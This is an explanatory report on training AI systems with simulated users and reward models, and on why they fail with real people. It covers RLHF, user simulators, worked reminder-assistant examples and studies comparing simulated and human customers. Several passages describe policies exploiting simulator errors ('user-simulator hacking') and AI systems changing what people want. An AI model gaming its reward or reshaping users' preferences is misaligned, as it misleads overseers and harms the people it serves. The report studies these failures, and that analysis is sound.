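# Training AI on simulated human preferences, and why it can fail with real people who respond to it

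## What does it mean to train an AI on simulated human preferences?

Training an AI system on simulated human preferences means using a model of people in place of real people during training. The model may be a formula, a neural network trained on records of human choices, or a language model instructed to act like a customer. It provides judgements of the AI's work, replies to its messages, or clues about what someone wants, which the developer would otherwise have to get directly from people. After training, the system interacts with real people, who may react differently from the model and whose wants may change as they interact with it.

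Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. For example, an assistant might plan a household's dinners by reading a request, asking questions, proposing meals and ordering the groceries. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses what to do in each situation. A *reward* is a numerical score for what it did, such as a high score for a week of dinners that the family likes and can afford. Training shifts the policy toward whatever earns the most reward over the whole interaction.

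Nobody has a formula for a good week of dinners, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) asks people to compare answers instead. *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), describes the usual method. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. The model then writes pairs of answers to the same request, and human annotators mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how a person would score the AI's behaviour. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because optimising too hard for an imperfect score can raise the score without improving the answers.

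The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Writing r for the score of an answer:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If one dinner plan scores 2 and another scores 1, the formula predicts that people will pick the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the ones annotators made. Comparisons lose some information. Ji and colleagues repeat an example in which one action is always worth 1, and another is worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise. The steady action wins most comparisons, although the risky one is worth 4 on average.

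In the last stage of this recipe, the policy learns from a model of the annotators, and no person reads its answers. Even ordinary RLHF therefore involves some simulation of human preferences, and newer methods rely on simulation more heavily.

### Three jobs for a model of people

One use of a simulated human is to label which of two outputs is better. A reward model learns to do this from human labels, but a developer can also replace most of those labels with a language model's comparisons. Ji and colleagues report a test of this on text summaries, in which human judges rated systems trained with AI labels about as highly overall as systems trained with human labels. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a version for tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing. The Kimi K2 model compares pairs of its own outputs against written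 criteria, and the results serve as reward.

A labeller looks at a finished answer, but a family rarely tells the dinner assistant everything it wants in the first message. *PersonaForge* (2026) examined 16,000 real sessions, many of them software and computer-use work, and found that 75.9% ran to more than one turn. The median among those had 10 user turns, and in 38.7% of them the user explicitly asked for a correction. To practise for such sessions, a system needs a partner who replies. A *user simulator* is a program, now usually a language model, that plays the person during training or testing.

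*MUSE* (2026) traces user simulators to a 2007 design that used hand-written rules to work through a stack of the user's goals, followed by simulators that learned from collections of dialogues. There are now two kinds. A *role-playing simulator* is a general language model instructed to act as a user ("you are a tired parent of two, you have forty pounds to spend, one child cannot eat nuts"). A *fine-tuned simulator* is a language model trained further on what real users wrote. For example, UserLM-8b was trained on 384,000 conversations between people and assistants to produce the human's side.

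A model of people may also produce no dialogue and serve only as an assumption about how wants turn into behaviour, which the AI uses to infer what people want from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, takes a record of someone's behaviour and computes a reward function that would account for it. To do so, it must assume something about how well people pursue what they want. Some methods assume that the person acts optimally, while others allow for mistakes.

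In an assistance game, the AI makes the same inference while interacting with a person. The two act in a shared environment and have the same reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. Because the AI's reward depends on the person's actual goal, it benefits from working out that goal by watching the person, asking questions, or noticing corrections.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an AI assistant to help a person build a house in the block-building game Minecraft. The person has one of more than 10^400 possible houses in mind, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. Each correct block placed or wrong block removed earns a point, and each mistake loses one. The researchers tried several kinds of simulated builder to take the person's place in training. Some were trained by reinforcement learning alone, on the assumption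 that people act more or less optimally. Others learned to imitate people from 18 recorded building sessions with five participants, and a third group combined imitation with planning. Once the researchers had fixed a simulated builder, training the assistant became an ordinary optimisation problem of finding the policy that does best alongside that particular builder.

One training run can use one model to play the user and another to label the outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how their method might extend to chat assistants. One language model, possibly fine-tuned on real chats, acts as a person with a task, and the assistant has to infer the task from what this simulated person writes. At the end of the conversation, a second language model judges whether the assistant completed the task.

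### Why developers simulate people

The obvious reason to simulate users is to save money and time. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) measured the cost of having several language models play a business customer. With one inexpensive model, the user's side of a conversation cost about $0.0175. Reinforcement learning repeats each task many times, and one pass with 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks came to about $1,100. If people took part in those 64,000 conversations instead, at ten minutes each, they would spend more than 10,000 hours on one pass, and training may need many.

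Scale and privacy are also reasons to use simulation. According to *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026), preparing a model for a single business domain takes thousands of multi-turn conversations, including rare requests and hostile ones. Companies have logs of real conversations, but the logs contain names, payment details and other sensitive data, and cleaning them takes a lot of work. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025), a position paper, argues more generally that simulation helps most where real data is scarce, sensitive or not available in the needed quantity.

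Using simulated people also spares real people from the many mistakes a policy makes early in training. If the dinner assistant suggests satay to a simulated child with a nut allergy, nobody gets ill, and the policy still receives a low score.

The last attraction is control over the variety of preferences. A developer who relies on real families gets whichever ones turn up, but can simulate a thousand vegetarians, or five hundred people who cannot say what they would like to eat. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based simulation for AI agents, describes a method that automatically rewrites precise requests into vague ones so that the agent learns when to ask a question. Other methods in the survey simulate emotional users, or users with lasting personas. This control is only as good as the developer's idea of what people are like, and a thousand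 simulated vegetarians may all behave alike because the same language model produces them.

### How common simulated users are

Published training recipes from 2025 and 2026 suggest that simulated users have become standard in training agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools over many steps. The Kimi K2 report describes one such data pipeline in unusual detail. The pipeline started with more than 3,000 real software tools and over 20,000 invented ones, generated thousands of agents to use them, and had those agents carry out tasks for simulated users with distinct communication styles and preferences. Another language model checked each conversation against written success criteria, and only the successful ones went into the training data, which yielded tens of thousands of examples.

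Moonshot acknowledges in its report that simulation has limited fidelity, so the pipeline also includes environments where code really runs. These help with programming tasks but don't check whether the simulated users resemble real ones.

The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from Upstage, describes a similar arrangement, in which a simulated user refines the requirements, asks follow-up questions about intermediate results and steers the assistant as it works. Simulated data alone, with no dedicated reinforcement learning, brought the model to 60 points on Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents. This score shows that the model learned from the simulated conversations, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would perform with real customers, because a language model also plays the customer in Tau2-Bench.

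Both pipelines use the simulator to generate examples, which the system then imitates. Other methods keep the simulated user inside the reinforcement-learning loop, where it responds to whatever the current policy does. Jain and Sandhu observe that interactive tests and multi-turn reinforcement learning increasingly work this way. Li and colleagues treat user simulation as one of three main uses of simulation in training agents, because they consider real users too erratic or too few for reinforcement learning. Of the eight user-simulation methods they list, seven train without access to a real environment, and the eighth, OpenClaw-RL, learns from live users.

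Researchers now also build simulators specifically for training. *MIMESIS* (October 2026) presents two small models as training environments for interactive agents and compares them with general models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, playing the user. These examples don't show what share of all training relies on simulated people, and companies that keep their methods private may use them more or less than published work suggests. Simulators can also be widely used without being accurate. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), for instance, GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 on an index of similarity to human users, while humans compared with one another scored 92.7.

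### What the simulation holds fixed

A simulated user can respond to an AI by answering its questions, complaining about the budget or rejecting a suggestion of fish. But most simulators assume that what people want, and how they judge and react, does not depend on what the AI has done to them. This report will call this the *fixed-human assumption*.

The assumption is explicit in the Minecraft game's human model. At the start of each game, the program draws a goal, θ, and keeps it fixed until the end. The human model, π_H(action | s, θ), gives the probability of each action based on that goal and the present state s, meaning the blocks, the players' positions and what they carry. The simulated builder does react when the assistant puts up a wall, because the wall changes s. But if two builders have the same goal and face the same half-finished wall, the model gives them identical probabilities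 for the next move, even if one has had ten minutes of good help and the other ten minutes of blunders, because neither θ nor s includes a builder's loss of patience.

Laidlaw and colleagues say that they use this form for simplicity, and that a person's policy could in general depend on the history. They found that a human model with a memory of earlier moves predicted their players better, so they relaxed that assumption but kept the goal fixed. In their proposed chat version, the state would hold all previous messages, so the simulated person's replies could depend on anything the assistant had said, but the task and the standard of success would stay fixed.

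Role-playing simulators usually have fixed preferences too, because their instructions set them. In the tests that Jain and Sandhu examined, each simulated customer follows a private brief with a persona, a goal and a list of what the customer knows, along with a rule to continue until the goal is met. Their fidelity score counts it as a failure when the simulated customer abandons the goal or accepts too little. This makes sense for a test that has to pose the same problem every time, and they say explicitly that they measure obedience to the brief, not human realism. But real customers sometimes give up, settle for less, or leave wanting something they hadn't thought of before the conversation.

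The assumption fails only when the AI's own behavior changes what the simulated user wants. If the simulated parent mentions the nut allergy only in the fourth message, the assistant has just learned about an allergy that was in the brief all along. A developer could even script the family to turn vegetarian in March. The family's preferences would then change, but the assumption would still hold because the change would happen whatever the assistant did.

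Standard reinforcement learning uses one reward function throughout. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) instead sets out a formal model with a set Θ of possible reward functions. Each θ can stand for a person's current preferences, beliefs or emotions, and the AI's actions can influence which θ the person comes to have. An action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person later judges it.

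*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that standard methods treat preferences as unchanging and independent of other people, and accepts this simplification as reasonable when interactions are short and can be separated from their social setting. That probably includes a single request for a pancake recipe, but probably not a planner that decides what a family eats for three years.

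*Distribution shift* is any difference between the situations and responses a system met in training and those it meets in use. Training with simulated people can cause it in two ways. One is *response error*, in which the simulator reacts differently from a real person to the same AI behaviour in the same situation. For example, the simulated parent patiently answers six questions about spices, where a real one closes the app after two. Errors like this are present from the first conversation, and in principle a developer can find them by sending the same messages to the simulator and to real people.

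An *attitude change* is a change in a person's wants, beliefs, trust or feelings that the AI's behaviour causes. After some months of reliable menus, the parent may stop checking the ingredients, or the children may come to expect the three dishes the assistant proposes most often. Higher ratings from the family would not show whether the assistant had learned their tastes or changed them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same objection to defining success as satisfying expressed preferences, because that definition cannot distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that shapes what they come to want. Even a simulator that matched every one of the family's replies in the first week could give misleading replies months later, once the assistant's menus had changed what the family likes.

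## Why can a system that succeeds with simulated people fail with real ones?

In reinforcement learning, the *environment* is everything outside the policy that affects what happens next. A chess program's environment is the board and the opponent, while a conversational assistant's is mostly the person it is talking to. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, where the user's reaction to the conversation so far and the assistant's latest message determines the next situation the assistant faces. A developer who replaces people with a user simulator therefore replaces the environment, and the policy learns to do well with the simulator.

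Write h for the history so far, a for the AI's next action and u for the person's reaction. The simulator's reaction rule is a conditional distribution, meaning a probability for each possible reaction given what came before. Real people have one too:

P_sim(u | h, a) and P_real(u | h, a)

For the dinner assistant's sixth question about spices, for example, P_sim might put a patient answer at 95% and P_real at 50%.

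Over a whole conversation, such differences multiply. The probability of a particular conversation is the product, turn by turn, of the policy's probability of each action and the person's probability of each reaction. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, assess a simulator by dividing the real probability of a conversation by its simulated probability. In the simplest case the policy's terms are the same above and below the line, so they cancel and leave only the reactions:

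P_real(conversation) / P_sim(conversation) = product over all turns of P_real(u | h, a) / P_sim(u | h, a)

If a simulator makes a cooperative reply 10% more likely than it really is at every turn, a run of ten cooperative replies is about 2.6 times as likely in simulation as with real people.

### Adding a state of mind

To represent attitude change, the model needs another variable. In the Minecraft game, θ was only the builder's fixed goal. Let it now cover the person's wants, beliefs, trust and feelings. The person then has two rules:

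Reaction: P(u | h, a, θ)

Change of state: P(next θ | h, a, θ)

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose building test users from a similar pair of components. One updates the simulated user's state as the conversation goes on, following a profile such as "low patience", and the other writes the user's next message.

Response error is a mistake in the reaction rule. The other rule governs how attitudes change, and the fixed-human assumption makes the next θ independent of *a*. Even with a perfect reaction rule, a simulator would go wrong after a month of bad menus because it would be using the wrong θ.

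In principle, a good enough P_sim(u | h, a) could learn how people react after a month of bad menus without θ, because a full history contains everything the AI has done. But a simulator trained on single conversations can't learn this, because its training data doesn't connect a conversation to the month before it. Even perfect predictions of the family's reactions would not show whether the assistant had learned their tastes or changed them.

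### An invented example: the reminder assistant

Suppose an assistant can send someone 0, 1 or 3 reminders a day about things like paying a bill or phoning the dentist. Each reminder the person acts on adds 1 point to the day's score, and every reminder sent subtracts 0.2 for annoyance. If the assistant sends n reminders and the person acts on a share p of them, the day's score is n × (p − 0.2).

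The simulated person acts on 60% of reminders, no matter how many arrive. The real person also acts on 60% when they get no more than one a day, but on only 10% when they get three a day.

| Reminders a day | Score with the simulated person | Score with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.3 |

Training selects three reminders a day because that policy has the highest simulated score, 1.2. The same policy scores −0.3 with the real person, which is worse than sending nothing. *Regret* is how much worse a policy does, by the person's true standard, than the best available policy. The best policy here, one reminder a day, would have scored 0.4, so the regret is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

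A careful developer could easily miss this. Suppose she sets aside a thousand simulated users for a final test. They also heed 60% of all reminders, so the assistant scores 1.2 again. Suppose she also has logs from an earlier version of the product, which sent everyone one reminder a day. Those people heeded 60%, as the simulator predicts. A million more of these logs would make her more confident without revealing the problem, because none of them contains a day with three reminders. Logs from after the launch would include the 10% rate. But if she refitted the simulator to those logs alone, still with one rate for every schedule, it would then be wrong about one reminder a day.

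The 10% could come from either kind of failure. Three reminders a day may be too many to act on, so the person ignores most of them from the first day. A short trial with real people would reveal this response error. Or the person may heed 60% in the first week, get fed up, and swipe the reminders away unread by the second month. The same short trial would miss this attitude change and make three a day look effective.

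An inaccurate simulator can still lead to the best policy, though, as long as its errors don't change which policy comes out ahead. Three a day beats one a day whenever the person heeds more than a third of them. If the true rate were 40%, the simulator would still be quite inaccurate, but training on it would produce the best policy anyway.

### Why training finds the simulator's errors

In the example, the simulator is right about two of the three options, but training selects the one it gets wrong. We should expect this from optimisation, because a policy can earn a high simulated score either by being good or by being overrated, and training rewards both equally. If the simulator underrates a policy, training passes over it and nobody notices. The more policies there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one of them scores highly by mistake, and a language model has a huge number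 of possible policies because it can say so many things.

Training also pushes the policy toward behaviour on which no one has checked the simulator. Records of real people come from their dealings with some earlier system, and a new policy can only beat that system by doing something different. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes the same problem for controllers, the programs that steer machines. A model of the machine can have a small error on its training data and still produce a poor controller, because the data depend on which controller was running when they were collected. One traditional answer is to vary the inputs deliberately while collecting data, so that the model covers more of what the machine might do. With people, this would mean, for example, sending some of them three reminders a day to see how they respond. Developers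 use simulation partly to avoid such experiments.

Even simulators trained on real conversations can fail to predict how people will respond. Suh and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned simulator learns what people write after the kinds of conversation history in its training data. As the assistant's policy changes during training, it can steer conversations away from those kinds of history. The simulator's replies then become unrealistic, and the policy can exploit them.

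*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports an example, which it calls user-simulator hacking, from training agents that use software tools. In training, a language model played the user at either a low or a high temperature, a setting that controls how much its replies vary. The agent trained with the low-temperature user kept earning high reward in training, but when another model, GPT-4.1, played the user, its score rose at first and then fell as training went on. The agent trained with the high-temperature user didn't show this decline. Both users were language models, so the experiment is evidence of over-fitting to one simulator and doesn't show how either agent would have done with people.

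Suh and colleagues found a similar gap by swapping simulators after training. They trained one assistant with a role-playing simulator and another with a simulator fine-tuned on real chats, and language models graded the resulting conversations out of 100. When the role-playing simulator played the user, the assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained on role-play scored 72.9 and the other 82.5. A developer who had tested only with the role-playing simulator would have seen almost no difference between them. In a further comparison, using an assistant trained on a slightly more realistic kind of role-play, the gap grew as conversations got longer, as one would expect if errors compound.

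Training on simulated people can still produce a system that works with real ones. *Virtual-Taobao* (2018) describes a simulator of shoppers on Taobao, Alibaba's retail site, learned from hundreds of millions of customer records. The researchers trained product-search policies in it, constraining the policies' actions to reduce over-fitting, and the policies did significantly better online than traditional supervised methods. I think a constraint would also have helped in the reminder example. A rule against schedules that never appear in the logs would have left the assistant at one reminder a day, which happens to be the best choice. But such a rule would also forbid a new schedule that people would have liked.

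### Why records of real people can miss it

Recorded conversations with real people contain only the users' replies to the system they were using at the time, so they may not be a better check than more simulated conversations. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested how much this matters using 89 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. One simulator, from an earlier project, SWE-Together, worked from a list of the programmer's later messages and the conditions for sending each one. Its replies matched the real ones almost as well as the researchers' own simulator's did, scoring 51.3 out of 100 for similarity, compared with 53.2 for theirs.

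The researchers then replayed each session with two new agents. They told one to repeat the things the programmer had objected to and the other to avoid them. With a faithful simulated programmer, the second agent should win more often, since it finishes the work with less correction. It won 66.3% of comparisons with the researchers' simulator, counting ties as half. With the SWE-Together simulator it won 55.6%, which is too close to 50% to rule out chance. When an agent left the recorded path, that simulator had no scripted message that fitted, and in 96.1% of its replays it at some point just accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. No programmers took part in the replays, so the test assumes, reasonably, that they would have preferred not to repeat their complaints.

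Records can also mislead a developer about why people behaved as they did. Tennenholtz and colleagues examine a common method in which an annotator reads each finished conversation and gives the user a label such as "easily frustrated". Developers then train the simulator to act out that label. But the assistant in the recorded conversation may have caused the frustration by being unhelpful. In that case, the label turns a change in attitude into a permanent trait, and the simulated user gets angry even with an assistant that answers perfectly.

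In their numerical example, shoppers buy one item 80% of the time when an assistant recommends it, and another item 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its shoppers bought something. If the simulator therefore labels half of shoppers "will buy" and half "won't buy", a new assistant that always recommends the first item still appears to succeed 50% of the time, although its true rate is 80%. A simulator can thus hide an improvement as well as a disastrous result like the one in the reminder example.

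The researchers also trained simulators on real shoppers' conversations with nine shopping assistants and tested them with four others. With a very terse assistant, real shoppers wrote 11.7 words per turn and showed negative sentiment in 11.9% of cases. The standard simulator wrote 25.4 words per turn and showed negative sentiment in 26.8% of cases. A version that updated the user's state at every turn and was given a description of the assistant came very close to the real shoppers, at 11.8 words and 12.2%. So a simulator can adjust to an assistant it wasn't trained on, at least over a few turns of shopping for shoes. The test doesn't show whether it could predict the same shopper's patience after three months.

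### Noisy labels and wrong goals

This failure differs from random noise in the data, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose 20% of the entries in the reminder logs, picked at random, record a heeded reminder as ignored or the reverse. A true rate of 60% then appears as 56%, and the simulator scores one reminder a day at 0.36 and three at 1.08, so training still picks three. Correcting the logs would change the scores slightly but would not change the decision.

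Now suppose the developer also has equally noisy logs from people who received three a day. Their true rate of 10% looks like 26%, so three a day scores 0.18, and training correctly picks one a day. In this example, noisy data about the relevant behaviour are more useful than perfect data about a different behaviour. With enough data, random mistakes of this kind shrink the measured difference between good and bad options without favouring a particular bad one. Tennenholtz and colleagues report that their turn-by-turn method stayed stable when they corrupted 30% of the annotator's labels. Those labels described the simulated user's state, so the result doesn't show that preference training tolerates as much noise, but it does suggest that noise and a change of policy are separate problems.

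A system can also learn the wrong goal from entirely correct data, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Suppose everyone in the training data puts their most important task at the top of their list. A policy that prompts people to do the top task will score exactly as well as one that prompts them to do the most important task, and checking the labels won't distinguish the two. If the assistant has learned the first policy and a user lists tasks alphabetically, it will remind them to air the duvet while their tax return is overdue.

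The assistant that sends three reminders a day has the goal its developer intended, which is to maximise heeded reminders minus annoyance. It fails because the simulator wrongly predicted how people would respond. It needs evidence about how people respond to three reminders a day, and more varied to-do lists would not help. A system can have both the wrong goal and wrong predictions, and fixing one does not fix the other.

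### Training on wants that change on a schedule

If people's wants change after training, an obvious idea is to make them change during training too. One such proposal distinguishes *static alignment*, in which a system keeps pursuing what people wanted at the time of training, from *dynamic alignment*, in which it pursues whatever they want now. For example, parents first tell an AI babysitter to stop their children arguing, but later decide that constructive arguments are good for the children. A dynamically aligned babysitter would then allow constructive arguments, while a statically aligned one would keep stopping them.

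To train a dynamically aligned system, the developer rewards it for recognising and fulfilling whatever desire a person expresses. Real people's desires may be too alike for this, so one proposal is to use simulated desires, which the developer can vary at will. The simulated people might first want only A, then only B, then only C. Fulfilling any particular desire eventually stops earning reward, so the developer hopes the system learns the general rule "do what people want now". For static alignment, the developer could show the system the same range of desires but reward it for fulfilling only one fixed kind.

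The author expects static alignment to be easier to produce because its target doesn't change, and concedes that the dynamic version may have the wrong-goal problem again, learning something that fits the training data but not what it meets after deployment. A system that has seen only clear changes in what people want might learn to obey the most recent request, which works until a tired parent says something at midnight that they don't mean. It might also fail to recognise a desire unlike any in training. Testing is also hard because the two kinds of system behave alike until somebody's wants change, so a tester would have to stage a change that the system treats as real.

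The proposal rests on argument rather than experiment, but it addresses a real weakness. People change their minds for reasons unrelated to their software, and a dinner assistant trained on changing tastes might adapt better when a doctor tells the father to cut down on salt.

A schedule, however, leaves out the changes that the AI itself causes. In the notation above, the next θ depends only on the date and the present θ, whereas the formal model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* also lets the AI's action a affect it. During training, wants change many times but never in response to the system's behaviour, so the system gets no practice at noticing that it is wearing someone out and no penalty for wearing them out.

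Suppose the developer applies the schedule to the reminder assistant. In January the simulated people want reminders about exercise, and in March they switch to bills. The assistant learns the switch and sends the right reminders in both months. It still sends three a day, because every simulated person still heeds 60% of them. To train it to send fewer, the developer would have to make the simulated people heed a smaller share of reminders as the number grows, so she would need to know how quickly real people start ignoring them.

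## How closely do simulated users match real people?

The cleanest test keeps the AI system and the task the same and changes only who plays the user. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Tau2-Bench extends, makes this fairly easy. Each simulated customer works from a private brief, such as returning an air purifier, and an automatic check compares the company's final database with what it should look like. Researchers can give the same brief to a person and see what changes.

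In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared simulated users with real people on 165 airline and retail tasks. They recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, giving 495 conversations. GPT-5.2 was always the agent, and 31 language models each played the customer in the simulated conversations. After each conversation with a real person, the participant filled in a survey about the agent, and language models rated the same conversation.

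### An index of similarity

Zhou and colleagues combine six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four of them concern how customers behave. For each habit, such as using a polite word, the researchers take the simulator's rate M and the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a similarity of about 48. The fifth comparison sorts tasks into five levels of difficulty and averages the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The sixth averages the gap between the model's survey ratings and the participants'. The researchers convert both gaps to scores where 100 means a perfect match, then average all six scores with equal weight.

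| Component | Examples of what it measures | Best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1 | People compared with other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, punctuation | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information | How much detail the customer gives, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt, pushback | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
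| Task success | The agent's success rate at each difficulty | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Overall index | | 76.0 | 92.7 |

The last column compares the three groups of participants with one another, so 92.7 is roughly the best score we could expect from a simulator.

About two-thirds of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7 comes from communication style and ratings. Some of that may be harmless. For example, the style score includes overuse of dashes, which an agent can probably handle. A low index also doesn't necessarily mean that success rates are misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.9 overall, but its average error on success rates was 8.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1-point difference between groups of people.

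The behavioural scores also compare averages across all customers. If a few people are extremely polite and the rest are curt, a simulator whose customers are all mildly polite could get a perfect score for politeness. The score for reacting to errors counts angry or accusing words anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake, as the researchers acknowledge.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. The four simulators fine-tuned for human-like behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2. A newer one, UserLM-2.0, improves on earlier simulators, but *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that its conversations still differ substantially from real ones.

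### Polite, thorough and easily pleased

In one task from Zhou and colleagues' study, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human customer said what they wanted, gave a name and postcode when asked, and answered a later question with "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the customer, wrote full sentences, explained that it had forgotten the order number, and thanked the agent for its help. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

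In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised for not knowing which booking was right, then told the agent to add three bags to the open one, which it had just learned was for a different trip. Across all tasks, GPT-4o switched to an alternative request in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's.

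Simulated users are also too agreeable outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones about planning trips, meals, presents and learning new skills. The simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations and promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.6%. People gave purely positive feedback in 25.1% and promised to follow the advice in 13.6%. Some of the difference may be due to the assistants, because people talked to models from several companies while the simulated users talked only to GPT models.

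The differences between simulated users and people vary by setting. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), which tests AI systems that help someone through a visual task, simulated users described their own next action in 23.8% of utterances, compared with 1.3% for people, who mostly acted without announcing it. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) examined 24 simulators on coding and writing and also found a large gap, including simulated behaviours that real users did not show.

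The models' ratings are also too high overall. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants in Zhou and colleagues' study. Its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than theirs by 55% of the scale, and its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so subtracting a constant from every rating would not correct the error. Wang and colleagues had outside annotators rate the simulated conversations, so both sets of ratings covered the same assistants. On a scale from 0 to 2, the simulated users rated practical usefulness at 1.997, and the annotators rated it at 1.820.

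τ-bench's automatic check doesn't settle whether a conversation succeeded, because participants often disagreed with it. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it passed to be failures or only partial successes. Either side can be wrong, since a customer may overlook a mistake and later audits found faults in some of the benchmark's tasks and checks. But a system trained on the check would be learning to meet a standard quite different from the customer's.

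### Do simulators make tasks easier?

The agent in Zhou and colleagues' study succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with real customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding on as many as 77.8%. The researchers call this an "easy mode", because customers who supply every detail and never get cross make the tasks much easier. The agent did worse with the fine-tuned simulators than with people, which the researchers attribute to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions.

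In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first had four language models play the customer on all 115 tasks. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, so the choice of simulator alone could change the agent's score by almost 9 percentage points.

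They then gave 18 of the retail tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose the tasks, they ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and picked three at each level of success, from none out of five to five out of five, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, so the simulation was a little too easy on average, which fits the "easy mode" claim.

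Simulation made some moderate tasks look too easy, but it made the hardest ones look impossible. On the three tasks where simulated customers had succeeded 60% of the time, Americans succeeded 39.0% of the time. On the three where simulated customers had failed every time, Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time.

The result for the hardest tasks partly reflects how the researchers chose them. If simulated customers never succeed on a task, people can only do the same or better. With only five attempts, a task could also land in the hardest group through bad luck. When the researchers asked the simulated customers to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 changed difficulty level. Luck doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39.0% as easily, but that drop was measured on only three tasks.

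Both studies found that simulators are somewhat too easy on average, even though the studies used different agents and selections of tasks. The error varies too much between tasks for a developer to correct it by subtracting the same few points from every simulated score.

Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated customers. They judged that the customer alone was at fault in 62.2% of the conversations with people, but in 40.0% of the simulated ones. People misread the task or did only part of it. These failures still matter for training the agent, because real customers will misunderstand things too, and an agent trained with simulated customers gets less practice at noticing when that happens.

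A simulator can also match some groups of people better than others. The study compared white Americans who mostly speak Standard American English with Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the white participants and 39.4% with the Black participants. The average gap between simulated and human success rates, calculated level by level, was 11.7 percentage points for the white participants and 20.3 for the Black participants. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% for white participants and 33.4% for Black participants, although the last figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

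Telling the simulator whom to play did not reliably reduce its error. When the researchers gave it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, its average error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points. When they gave it a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi, its average error for Kenyan participants rose by 8.6 points. A developer who asks a language model to simulate a thousand Kenyan customers may therefore get less accurate results than with the default simulator.

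A simulated user can be very unrealistic and still predict well how often an agent will succeed with real people, if the task needs little from the user. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) tested an agent that finds and moves objects and can ask the user which one they mean. On 50 tasks, it succeeded 27 times with a person and 29 times with a simulated user, although the person's answers averaged 4.3 words and the simulator's 30.2. A short answer like "the blue one" is enough if there is only one blue object. Most of the small difference in success came from human answers that didn't distinguish the right object from similar ones.

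### Following instructions is a different test

A simulator may also fail by ignoring its instructions, which changes the task the agent has to solve. Jain and Sandhu measured this with GPT-5.5 as the agent and seven language models as the customer, on 375 tasks in telecoms, airlines, retail and banking. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about six pass-or-fail criteria for each task and graded the simulated customers, who had to meet every criterion to pass. The seven models' average pass rates ranged from 59.9% to 86.4%. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on the simulator.

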